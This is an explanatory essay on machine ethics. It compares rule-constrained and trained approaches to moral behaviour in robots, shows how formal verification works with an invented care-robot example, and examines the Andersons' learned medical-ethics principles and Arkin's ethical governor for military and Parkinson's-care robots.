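# Constraining or training machines to act morally, and which of the two can be formally verified

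## Two ways to build moral behaviour into a machine, and what formal verification proves

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make computers and robots behave in morally acceptable ways when no person directs each step. It draws on moral philosophy, logic and robotics. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) put off the question of whether a machine can be a genuine moral agent and described the engineering problem as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents.

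For decades engineers could mostly avoid having to build moral behaviour into machines. Factory robots work in areas that keep untrained people out, and a robotic floor cleaner is too weak to do much damage. Neither safeguard works for a care robot, which shares a home with the person it looks after and must be capable enough to be useful. In May 2016 researchers from several disciplines discussed such machines at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, under the title "Engineering Moral Agents". Fisher, List and colleagues reported on the discussion the same year in *Engineering Moral Machines*. They distinguished two ways of building a moral machine and claimed that one has a clear advantage because it can be verified by mathematical proof.

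### Constraining and training

Fisher and colleagues define the constraint-based approach as "explicitly constraining the actions of an AI system in accordance with moral norms". Somebody writes down rules or principles, and the program checks the machine's intended actions against them. Their example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to avoid harming humans or letting them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. They treat the laws as a very simple starting point, since they don't specify how a machine should choose between sparing one person a grave harm and sparing several people a lesser one.

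In the training approach, engineers teach the system to "recognise and correctly respond to morally challenging situations". They collect moral decision problems, label each with the judgement they want, and use a learning algorithm to find the pattern, much as a program learns to spot cancer cells in medical images. A hybrid approach combines learned parts with fixed norms. The seminar produced little on hybrids beyond the remark that their advantages and disadvantages are less clear.

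Constraining a machine with norms requires formalising them, which is harder than stating them. Fisher and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, in great pain from electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Many readers will feel sure that the match should be interrupted. A programmer has to write a principle that gives this answer and settles whether the number of viewers matters at all.

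The seminar considered several notations for moral requirements. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, expresses duties directly. Decision theory assigns numbers to outcomes and ranks options by their totals, which suits utilitarianism better than other moral theories. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a more neutral format, a function that takes the set of available options and returns the subset that is morally permissible. The function is defined by a list of the properties that matter in a given context and a ranking of sets of those properties. A property can concern an option's consequences or its relation to the context, such as whether it breaks a local norm.

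A notation for norms does not settle conflicts between them. Allen and colleagues describe the engineer's choice as between hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, and soft constraints, which can give way to other goals. Ethicists similarly distinguish absolute duties from prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. Someone still has to decide how much weight each duty gets. The finished machine will behave inoffensively only while the situations it meets fit the constraints its designers foresaw.

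*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up to the same seminar, describes further practical problems. Ethical guidelines are abstract, so designers must tie a word like "harm" to sensor readings, and they usually end up with one narrow interpretation of it. They must also write out any common sense the rules assume, and using a more expressive language for this means each inference requires more computation.

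How much this should count against constraints depends on what the machine is for. Fisher and colleagues concede that nobody has a complete formalisation of common-sense morality. But Kai Spiekermann, a participant, pointed out in the closing discussion that nobody expects people to have one either, and that they agree on clear-cut cases and argue about the rest. A robot that reminds patients to take their pills needs only the norms for that job. Charisi and colleagues take a similar view on technical grounds, recommending symbolic methods, which use explicit logical rules, for limited domains whose problems designers can predict.

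According to Fisher and colleagues, training can start without a complete theory, given a rich enough database of problems with target judgements. They also list several drawbacks. Training is slow, resource-intensive and error-prone, and in the extreme case engineers may have to repeat it for each new system. The examples need agreed answers, but moral philosophers disagree about the answers. Finally, a machine that learns its morality from large amounts of data may be unable to explain why its actions are moral, and many regard this ability as a crucial part of moral agency.

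The point about disagreement deserves more weight than the report gives it, because training only moves the philosophical dispute from the rules to the labels. Charisi and colleagues add that every learning system must be configured to attend to some features of the data and ignore others. Designers who give it the consequences of actions but not the motives have gone a long way towards choosing a moral theory, whether or not they meant to. Allen and colleagues also worried about relying on moral education for machines, because it doesn't work all that reliably on humans.

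Fisher and colleagues cite four systems and say that builders in this field typically meant such systems as proofs of concept. Their example of training is Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson's program, which learns an ethical principle from judged cases. Their other three examples use constraints. Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed an "ethical governor" that blocks forbidden actions. Alan Winfield and colleagues' robot simulates the outcome of each of its options. Louise Dennis and colleagues' software agent picks the least bad plan for an unmanned aircraft in trouble.

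### Distinctions that resemble this one

Writers on machine ethics use several other pairs of terms that sound like constraint against training and divide the field in slightly different places.

The most common pair of terms is "top-down" and "bottom-up", from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). Fisher and colleagues treat it as another name for their own pair, which usually causes no problems. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) explains that a top-down designer translates existing knowledge, such as an ethical theory, into a mechanism, while a bottom-up designer gives the machine labelled data to learn from. The distinction is about where the moral content comes from. Dennis's lecture slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, raise a case that is hard to classify, in which someone designs a reward function top-down and the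 machine then learns its behaviour from the rewards. The moral content came from a theory, but the finished machine may contain no norm that checks its actions.

The term "hybrid" has an even looser meaning. For Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, a hybrid agent starts with rules or values and then modifies them. Charisi and colleagues also use the word for any combination of rule-based reasoning with statistical learning. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) admit in *Computational Machine Ethics* that the line between "bottom-up" and "hybrid" can depend on who is classifying the system.

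The philosopher James Moor drew a different distinction in 2006, between implicit and explicit ethical agents. His example of an implicit agent is a cash machine, which deals honestly with customers because its programmers made it pay out the right sums, although nothing inside it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons with them, much as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), prefer implicit agents wherever they are adequate, since designers can evaluate the moral choices while building the system. They reserve explicit agents for settings too unpredictable or complex for that. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that because an explicit ethical agent does not decide its own criteria of right and wrong, its developer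 or deployer has to make sure that its reasoning is ethical, and needs some way to verify it.

Dennis's slides reuse the word "constraint-based" for a different distinction, which is likely to cause confusion. She calls a system constraint-based if the ethics sits in one component that guides or restrains the rest, and "global" if ethical reasoning enters into every decision the system makes. A robot that scores every possible movement with a written utilitarian formula is global in her sense, even though its norm is explicit, as Fisher and colleagues require. Conversely, if engineers trained a neural network to veto bad actions and added it to an ordinary robot, the system would be constraint-based in her sense, even though its ethics came from training. The claim about verification applies to explicit norms, wherever they sit in the machine.

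Learned principles can also be explicit, as the Andersons' program, GenEth, shows. Each of its training cases compares two actions, records which is ethically preferable, and uses whole numbers to describe how far each action involves features such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. The program then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule to fit a set of examples, to produce a principle that people can read. Dennis and Slavkovik note that GenEth can use this principle to justify its verdicts, which might include preferring an option that is worse for privacy because it is better for safety.

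The rule came from training, but it is still a rule. This applies beyond GenEth, because designers of logic-based agents can either write the ethical rules in advance or have the agent learn them, according to *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024). Once a rule is in readable logical form, proving things about a program that follows it doesn't require knowing how the rule was produced. This slightly weakens the link the 2016 report makes between verifiability and the constraint-based approach.

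### A model, a property and an exhaustive search

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property in every case the model allows. The model is a simplified description of the system, precise enough to calculate with. The property is stated exactly, usually in logic. Dennis and Slavkovik describe two ways to do this. In deductive verification, one proves the property as a theorem from a logical description of the system. In model checking, a program explores every possible run of the model and looks for one that breaks the property. If it finds none, the property φ holds in the model M, written M ⊨ φ.

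In an invented example, a robot keeps an elderly man company at home. Its program tracks three yes/no facts: whether he has fallen, whether he has asked for quiet, and whether the robot's battery is low. The only moral rule is that the robot must call a nurse if he has fallen. The programmer writes four instructions, and at each moment the robot carries out the first one whose condition holds.

1. If he has asked for quiet and the battery is low, go and charge.
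2. If he has fallen, call a nurse.
3. If the battery is low, go and charge.
4. Otherwise, stay nearby.

Instruction 1 looks harmless (a man who wants quiet won't miss the robot for an hour). Three yes/no facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and here they all are:

| Fallen? | Quiet? | Battery low? | Instruction used | Action | Rule kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 4 | stay nearby | yes |
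| no | no | yes | 3 | charge | yes |
| no | yes | no | 4 | stay nearby | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | charge | yes |
| yes | no | no | 2 | call nurse | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | call nurse | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | call nurse | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | charge | **no** |

Suppose a tester tries the robot with none of the facts true, then with each fact true on its own, then with each pair of facts true. The robot passes all seven tests. It fails only in the eighth state, when the man has fallen, he had asked for quiet and the battery is low. A tester who picks four of the eight states at random will miss the fault half the time. An exhaustive search will always find it and return the failing state as a counterexample, which shows the programmer what went wrong. Moving instruction 2 to the top fixes the fault. Checking all eight states again then proves that the corrected program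 keeps the rule everywhere in the model.

With eight states, one could test them all. But each additional yes/no fact doubles the number, so twenty facts give 1,048,576 states, and there are far more possible sequences of states over time. Model checkers explore these automatically. Charisi and colleagues report that engineers widely use them to check the safety and reliability of robots, in both navigation and internal decision-making. The doubling is also why model builders leave out a great deal.

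The table consists of snapshots, and many properties worth proving are about what happens over time. Temporal logic is a logic with operators for this, chiefly "always" (written □) and "eventually" (written ◇). Go back to the faulty program, and add to the model that charging always finishes and that a fallen man stays down until help comes. Now compare two properties:

- □(fallen → call): at every moment, if he has fallen, the robot calls a nurse at that moment.
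- □(fallen → ◇call): whenever he has fallen, the robot calls a nurse sooner or later.

The faulty program violates the property that requires an immediate call, as the last row of the table shows. It satisfies the property that requires a call "eventually", because once the battery is full, instruction 1 no longer applies and instruction 2 takes over. A model checker given this weaker property would therefore correctly certify a robot that leaves a man on the floor while it recharges. If the model also allows for an unplugged charger, the program fails even the weaker property, and the checker produces a counterexample in which the man falls, the robot goes to the charger and it never calls. Choosing which property to check is a moral decision that can't be settled by mathematics.

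The lower levels of a real robot handle continuous sensor readings and motor commands, not tables of yes/no facts. In the arrangement Dennis describes, one layer turns sensor data into discrete beliefs, a decision-maker chooses based on those beliefs, and a control system carries out the choice. The decision-maker is often a BDI agent, a program that chooses plans using explicitly represented beliefs, desires and intentions, which are technical terms for items of data. In the invented robot, a belief would be the stored entry "the man has fallen", a desire would be the goal of getting him help, and an intention would be the plan of calling the nurse, once the program has committed to it. Because these items are explicit, a model checker can feed the agent every combination of beliefs and check what it selects.

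Dennis gives a small example with two beliefs, that there is an obstacle and that there is a path, which makes four combinations to check. The property to verify is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. This covers only what the agent believes and tries to do, so it can hold even if the sensors or brakes are faulty.

Dennis asks what there is to prove about ethics in particular. She defines an ethical reasoner as a function that takes a situation, an ethical encoding (the rules or numerical utilities someone has written down) and a set of actions, and returns the actions it recommends or allows. This resembles Dietrich and List's function from options to permissible options. Even if the people affected have approved the encoding, she lists several things left to verify. One can prove that the program always selects the least bad option according to its encoding,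 or prove "sanity" properties, such as that certain safety concerns or legal limits always prevail. One can also check whether the outcome is right in particular scenarios.

Her example of a smart home that would not evacuate people suggests why sanity properties are worth checking. The encoding gives people's safety a value of 10 and people leaving the house a value of −1, since leaving is a nuisance. The home follows the principle of double effect, which requires that the consequences be good on balance and that no bad consequence be intended. During a fire, leaving makes people safe, for a net value of 9. But leaving is the means to safety, so on the usual reading the home would have to intend something with a negative value, which the principle forbids. The fault is in the encoding, so the program could follow it perfectly, and someone who checked only that the program conforms to it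 would miss the problem.

Fisher and colleagues claim that a constraint-based approach has an advantage because formal verification can "(at least in principle)" test that the reasoning works as intended, especially if the system represents its moral reasoning symbolically. For trained systems, they ask only that training ideally take place before deployment and that someone "somehow" test the system's moral behaviour, though they mention one possible path to certification, from the Andersons and Vincent Berenz. Charisi and colleagues are similarly cautious a year later. They think one can "potentially" verify the high-level behaviour of a system that follows mathematically specified rules, but say researchers had only recently begun to try this for ethical questions. They describe machine learning as practically a black box and hard to certify.

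Verification is possible "in principle" only if someone has formalised the norms and the model is both small enough to search and similar enough to the machine. The claimed advantage is that verification can show whether the reasoning works as intended. Elsewhere in the same report, Fisher and colleagues set verification the much larger task of proving that a system's actions stay within the bounds of moral behaviour for its context. The companion robot with its instructions in the right order meets the smaller standard. To meet the larger one, its camera would also have to detect the fall, and a nurse would have to answer the phone.

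## A medication-reminding robot that learns a principle from ethicists' verdicts

GenEth, the program that turns judged cases into a readable rule, is part of the work that computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began in the mid-2000s. Their standard example is a robot that reminds an elderly patient to take a tablet. If the patient refuses, the robot must either notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or leave the patient alone. The Andersons train the machine on ethicists' answers to cases like this one. The learned rule is short enough to test on every possible combination of scores, by computer or by hand. Such a test shows that the rule works well for the choice between two actions it was learned from but is unsafe for ranking three, and the later robots have to rank six.

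### Four patients and eighteen cases

The Andersons started with utilitarianism because it is easy to program. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes their first program, Jeremy, which multiplies each affected person's expected pleasure or displeasure by its likelihood, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. They gave up on the theory because it can justify violating one person's rights to reach a higher total, such as by killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

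Anderson and colleagues preferred the theory of W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. One duty can override another, but Ross offered no way to tell which is stronger except intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. Their remedy was to collect cases where ethicists agree and have a learning program find a rule that fits the ethicists' answers.

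MedEthEx, the first program to learn a principle from ethicists' verdicts, advises on a single kind of dilemma. A competent adult has rejected a treatment, and the health worker who recommended it can either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Each action gets a score for how far it satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) each duty. On harm, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably cause severe harm that was preventable. Benefit has a similar scale. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. Three levels of harm at stake, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases.

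The program stores each case as a difference. Take a patient who refuses, on long-standing religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. In the order harm, benefit, autonomy, trying again scores (2, 2, −1) and accepting scores (−2, −2, 2). The ethicists' answer is to accept, so the program subtracts the scores for trying again from those for accepting and gets (−4, −4, 3). Accepting is far worse on harm and benefit, better on autonomy, and still right. MedEthEx learned from four such cases and their mirror images:

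| Patient | Verdict | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Refuses mild symptom relief because of false rumours about the drug | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Refuses chemotherapy, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Refuses simple surgery on a facial growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

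The learned rule is that the robot should try again if the patient's decision is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would bring either any harm or a severe loss of benefit. A check by hand of all 18 cases shows that the rule gives exactly one answer in each. The robot accepts the decision in 11 cases and tries again in 7.

Four examples are enough partly because people have already made most of the difficult judgments in scoring the cases. Deciding whether a patient's refusal is "fully autonomous", for instance, settles the hardest question about that patient. The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist.

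### A rule for refused tablets

GenEth works out its duties and scales in a dialogue with an ethicist, whereas MedEthEx started with both fixed. In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson go through one such dialogue about the reminder robot.

In the first case the patient will come to harm without the tablet, and the ethicist would notify the overseer. The ethicist names harm as the relevant feature. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm, on which a higher score means less harm. It scores notifying +1 and not notifying −1, a difference of 2. GenEth also makes a mirror image of the case, with a difference of −2, as an example the rule must reject.

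GenEth then searches for the rule, using Δ to mean the first action's score minus the second's. It starts with a rule that accepts everything, Δharm ≥ −2, and raises the bound one step at a time until the rule no longer accepts the mirror image. Here one step is enough, giving Δharm ≥ −1. With more duties and more cases, raising the bounds will sometimes exclude a case that the rule should accept, and GenEth then adds another clause with "or" to cover it.

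In the second case the tablet would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist favours leaving the patient alone. The preferred action is the one without the benefit, so GenEth proposes a duty to *minimise* benefit. The ethicist rejects this. The right action then does worse on the only duty considered so far, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for another duty that supports it. The ethicist adds respect for the patient's autonomy, and goes back to score autonomy in the first case too.

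The tablet in the third case would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist would notify. With only one grade of benefit, this case has the same scores as the second and the opposite verdict. GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist resolves it by widening the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2. Harm and autonomy still run from −1 to +1. The result is a principle with three clauses, also printed by Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. Action x is ethically preferable to action y if

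1. Δharm ≥ 1, or
2. Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
3. Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

Suppose Mrs Hale (an invented patient) refuses a tablet that would make her slightly more comfortable. The scores are (0, 1, −1) for notifying and (0, −1, 1) for leaving her alone, so the difference in favour of notifying is (0, 2, −2). Clause 1 fails because 0 is less than 1, clause 2 because 2 is less than 3, and clause 3 because −2 on autonomy is too low. The difference in favour of leaving her alone is (0, −2, 2), which satisfies clause 3, so the robot leaves her alone.

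Mr Brandt, another invented patient, refuses a tablet that would protect him from harm and make him slightly more comfortable. The difference in favour of notifying is (2, 2, −2), which satisfies clause 1, while the reversed difference, (−2, −2, 2), satisfies no clause, so the robot notifies. None of the three training cases had this combination of scores, so the principle has generalised a little.

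Anderson and Anderson then tried a fourth case, a patient who says nothing when the robot offers a tablet of small benefit. This patient has the same scores as Mrs Hale on the three duties, but the ethicist says the robot should notify someone that the patient isn't responding. The ethicist adds a duty to maximise interaction, and GenEth produces a principle with four clauses. Under the three-duty principle, the robot would have left the silent patient without notifying anyone. No proof about that principle could have revealed this mistake, because the two patients have identical scores under it.

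### Putting the principle into robots

The Andersons had already put a learned principle into a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) explains how the robot got its duty scores. An overseer enters the time for the medication, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it (none, some or considerable), the number of hours before that harm occurs, the greatest expected good, and the number of hours before the patient loses that good. The robot uses these figures to calculate how the scores change over time, so it may be able to accept a patient's refusal at noon but need to involve a nurse by evening.

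*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and physical versions of a later robot that has more to decide. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) sets out how it chooses. The robot reduces its surroundings to ten yes/no perceptions, such as whether the battery is low, whether it's time for a reminder and whether the patient has refused medication. Its six actions are to charge, remind, engage the patient, warn the patient, notify an overseer, or go back to waiting for a task. A decision tree, a learned sequence of yes/no questions, uses the perceptions to score each action on seven duties. A sorting routine then ranks the actions by using the principle to compare them two at a time, and the robot carries out the one ranked first.

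The tree is also trained on examples, which the project's ethicist supplied, so the robot contains two trained parts. This complicates the claim that a learned principle lets a machine justify itself. Liao and colleagues concede that the existing robot couldn't explain its choices, because much of its knowledge was implicit in the tree and in the cases behind the principle. They remedy this by translating all of that knowledge into a formal system of arguments and counterarguments, from which people can see why the robot chose one action and rejected another.

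Anderson and Anderson want the robot to rank all its options ethically so that ethics selects the best available action and doesn't only forbid bad ones. Such a robot may go and fetch help without being told to. But ranking requires more of the principle than the reminder dilemma did, because the comparisons between pairs of actions must now form a single order.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons evaluate their principles with an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. They count how often ethicists' answers to dilemmas match the machine's. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: medication reminding, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (Their text has 28 questions in each area, but the five ethicists gave only 140 answers, so there must have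 been 28 questions altogether.) The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of the 140 answers, or about 88%. A majority agreed with it on every question, and all five did on 17.

One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed every time. Without that person, the others agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. Around 60% of the questions were also cases that GenEth had learned from. GenEth always matches the project's verdicts on these, because it adjusts the principle until it fits every training case. On those questions, the other ethicists were in effect grading the project's own verdicts. Their agreement still matters, because the whole method depends on other ethicists sharing those verdicts. Only the remaining questions, about eleven, test whether the principle extends to new cases.

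The test gives decent evidence that a few outside ethicists share the project's judgements about some narrow dilemmas. Its only pass mark is "a significant number" of matches, and ethicists who agree can all be wrong. Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethically relevant features would raise the score. It probably would, but partly by telling the ethicists what to pay attention to. Eleven new questions are far too few for a statistical guarantee. Because GenEth's dilemmas each offer two actions, even a perfect score would be no evidence about a robot that has to choose among three.

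### Checking every possible action

Although the three-clause principle came from training, one can check it on every profile an action can have. The harm score has three possible values, benefit has five and autonomy three, which gives 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 profiles. The arithmetic that follows is this report's, not the Andersons'.

The principle was learned for a dilemma between notifying and leaving the patient alone. Notifying scores 0 or 1 on harm, 0, 1 or 2 on benefit, and −1 on autonomy, while leaving the patient alone gets the same scores with the signs reversed. This gives six combinations. The principle selects exactly one action in each, notifying in four and leaving the patient alone in two.

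Ranking needs something more, called transitivity. If the principle accepts x over y and y over z, it must also accept x over z. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues had treated it as an open question whether the relations between duties are transitive. In presenting GenEth, Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation and that a system can therefore use it to sort its actions. The three-clause principle does not define one. Take three actions, scored in the order harm, benefit, autonomy:

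- a = (0, −2, −1)
- b = (−1, 2, 1)
- c = (1, −2, 1)

| Comparison | Δharm | Δbenefit | Δautonomy | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | −4 | −2 | yes, by clause 1 |
| b over c | −2 | 4 | 0 | yes, by clause 2 |
| a over c | −1 | 0 | −2 | **no** |
| b over a | −1 | 4 | 2 | yes, by clause 2 |
| c over b | 2 | −4 | 0 | yes, by clause 1 |
| c over a | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes, by clause 1 |

The principle treats a and b as tied, and b and c as tied, but ranks c above a.

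Sorting routines save time by not comparing every pair. Given the list a, b, c, a routine that compares neighbours finds both pairs in an acceptable order and stops without comparing a with c. The robot then does a. But c is better than a on harm and autonomy and equal to it on benefit, so there is no reason to choose a. The robot's conduct would therefore depend on the order in which its options were listed. If the programmer had typed the list as c, b, a, the same routine would have put c first.

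The trouble comes from the first two clauses, each of which depends on only one duty. An improvement in harm counts as preferable however much benefit is lost, and a big enough gain in benefit counts as preferable however much harm it does. This never matters in the reminder dilemma, because any difference in harm or benefit there favors notifying. GenEth had no example of a conflict between the two and kept its rule as general as the examples allowed. The 45 profiles form 990 pairs, and in 642 of them the principle counts each profile as preferable to the other.

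This principle was learned for a choice between two actions with mirrored scores. Anderson and Anderson left larger sets of actions, and scores that aren't mirrored, to future work. The fault can be repaired. A robot could compare every pair and choose an action that no other action beats outright, where one action beats another outright if the principle prefers it to the other and not the other to it. Such an action always exists, because outright preferences under this principle never form a cycle. (An outright winner is never worse on harm, is at most 2 points worse on benefit, and leads by the full width of the scale on at least one duty. Around a cycle, the gains and losses on each duty would have to cancel. Harm could then never change, and cancelling a 4-point gain in benefit would take at least two steps that each gain 2 points of autonomy, which is more than the other steps can lose.)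 With the three actions above, the robot would pick b or c, never a.

None of this proves a fault in the eldercare robot, which uses a different principle with seven duties. But someone could run the same check on it. Its ten yes/no perceptions make 1,024 situations, some of them impossible, such as a battery that is both low and fully charged. Its six actions can be listed in 720 orders. A laptop could easily run the tree and the sorting routine on all 737,280 combinations and check whether the order ever changes the robot's choice. Anderson and colleagues had already noted that their logical format allows a program to confirm automatically that a principle is consistent.

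### Who supplies the verdicts and the scores

A robot could pass this check and still act on bad verdicts. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the Andersons' method rests on ethicists' intuitions. Intuitions are not arguments, and experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway them. Hooker and Kim also cite evidence that professional ethicists do no better than other people, though they admit in a footnote that this research concerns whether ethicists act on their beliefs and doesn't directly test their intuitions.

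The Andersons reply that ethics is a field of expertise like any other. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) write that it takes much study and experience, and that AI researchers should respect this. Anderson and colleagues write that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another, and Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should make no decisions where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may face such a case anyway, and that not choosing is itself a choice. This seems right for a robot already in the room with the patient. The Andersons' appeal to consensus works better as advice about which jobs to give robots.

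Neither reply fully addresses who picks the ethicists. Expertise is a reason to consult some ethicists, and consensus among them would make the choice matter less, but one project ethicist supplied the examples behind the robot's decision tree and many of the verdicts. GenEth at least leaves the verdicts open to inspection. A critic can trace each clause of a principle to the cases that produced it and dispute those cases one by one, which is much harder with models trained on the moral judgements of large crowds.

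The scores are also open to dispute. Hooker and Kim deny that notifying an overseer violates a patient's autonomy. On their account, one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with what the other is set on doing. A patient who would rather the nurse didn't know has a preference, and nobody has interfered with it. If a patient loses some privilege by refusing, informed consent on admission would settle the matter. Mrs Hale's −1 for autonomy should then be a 0. That makes the difference in favour of notifying at least −1 on autonomy, which satisfies clause 3, so she no longer has a clear claim to be left alone. Changing this one score changes the verdict, and the principle provides no way to decide which score is right.

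They also imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to benefit ten thousand shareholders, and argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit. As stated, the objection fails, because a GenEth principle compares each difference in scores with a threshold instead of adding the scores up. Anderson and Anderson say they chose this kind of rule after proving that simple weights could not capture how duties interact. But a version of the objection still applies, because Anderson and colleagues combine an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into one score, and someone has to decide where ten thousand small benefits belong on a scale that stops at 2.

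The Nao doesn't sense the "degree of harm" itself, so the overseer types it in. In Anderson and Anderson's design, the principle determines how to balance the duties, while other components must find the current scores and how likely they are to be correct. This is a reasonable way to organise a program, but it moves much of the difficulty into components that the Ethical Turing Test never examined. If an overseer enters "none" for the harm of missing a heart tablet, the robot will follow its principle correctly and still not notify anyone when the patient misses one. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found the same gap across the field. Builders of ethical reasoners either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or had an "oracle" supply the ethical facts. Dennis and Fisher add that nobody has a clear account of what makes a suitable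 ethical feature. The eldercare robot's duties include staying ready for work, which mostly depends on battery charge, and doing good to the patient, which no instrument measures.

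## A robot that steps in between patient and caregiver

The Andersons' eldercare robot uses its principle to rank every action it might take. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used ethics more narrowly, to check actions the robot had already proposed. In his design, the rest of the robot plans as usual, and a separate component called the ethical governor checks each action just before the robot carries it out. Arkin first built a governor for armed military robots. He and Jaeeun Shim later adapted it for a small humanoid robot that sits with people who have Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

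### Passing or blocking an action

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, presented a prototype that limits a robot's use of lethal force to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow. Let ρ be the lethal response that the robot proposes, and P the set of ethically permissible responses. The governor's output is

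- ρ itself, if ρ is in P;
- the null response, which means doing nothing, if ρ is not in P.

In Arkin and colleagues' design, when the governor blocks a response, it also notifies the robot's planner, which can look for another plan, and reports to the human operator which constraint the response might have broken. Any replacement therefore comes from the planner and has to pass the same check.

Each constraint is a record with six fields: its type (prohibition or obligation), its source, whether it is currently switched on, a short description in English, a longer one, and its logical form, which is the exact condition that the program tests. In a 2017 interview with Robohub, Arkin said that much of this work rests on first-order predicate logic, a standard logic for statements about objects and their properties.

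Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, says constraints of this kind make it mathematically certain that the robot will never reach a forbidden state. That guarantee depends on the program's ability to recognise a forbidden state. The laws of war require harm to be proportionate to the military objective, and Nallur thinks no known governor could judge that. He also found no experiments on how well robots with Arkin's architecture choose in difficult situations.

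### Facial masking and six rules

Parkinson's disease gradually takes away control of the muscles, including those of the face. Many patients develop a blank expression, called facial masking, so a caregiver can no longer see whether the patient is amused, embarrassed or hurt. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020) report in *Assistive robots for the social management of health* that other people tend to see someone with Parkinson's as less extraverted and more neurotic, and women with the disease as less supportive. Shim and Arkin (2015) argue in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* that this stigma worsens care and deprives patients of their dignity. They proposed a robot that sits in on the conversation and intervenes when it goes wrong.

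The robot has two components for this, which Shim describes in a project summary, *Intervening Ethical Governor*. An "ethical adaptor" looks for a gap between the patient's embarrassment and the caregiver's empathy, and responds with body language. The intervening ethical governor is for more extreme situations, in which somebody breaks an explicit rule. (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz credit the governor with detecting the empathy gap too, but none of its rules mentions shame or empathy.)

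The military governor had a single question to settle, whether to set a permission-to-fire variable to "true". A mediator does nothing most of the time, and its governor has to work out when to interrupt and what to say. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules and added a seventh field to each record, for the response that the rule triggers. They wrote four prohibitions and two obligations:

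| Rule | Fires when | What the robot may say |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | the patient's voice stays well above its usual level for a set time | asks if the patient is upset, or suggests calming down |
| No foul language | the robot recognises more foul words than a set limit | the same |
| No interrupting | the patient talks over the caregiver, and it isn't just "uh-huh" | the same |
| No withdrawal | the patient's voice stays below a threshold for a set time | asks if the patient feels bad, asks for an answer, or tells a joke |
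| Stay in the session | the seat sensor detects nobody for a set time | asks the patient to come back |
| Safety first | the situation matches a listed risk to the patient or the caregiver | warns that it isn't safe and asks everyone to stop |

The first five rules are about the patient's conduct, and no rule fires when the caregiver shouts. These rules constrain the robot in an unusual way, because they apply mostly to the patient and bind the robot only by determining when it speaks. Fisher and colleagues had in mind norms that restrict what the system itself does.

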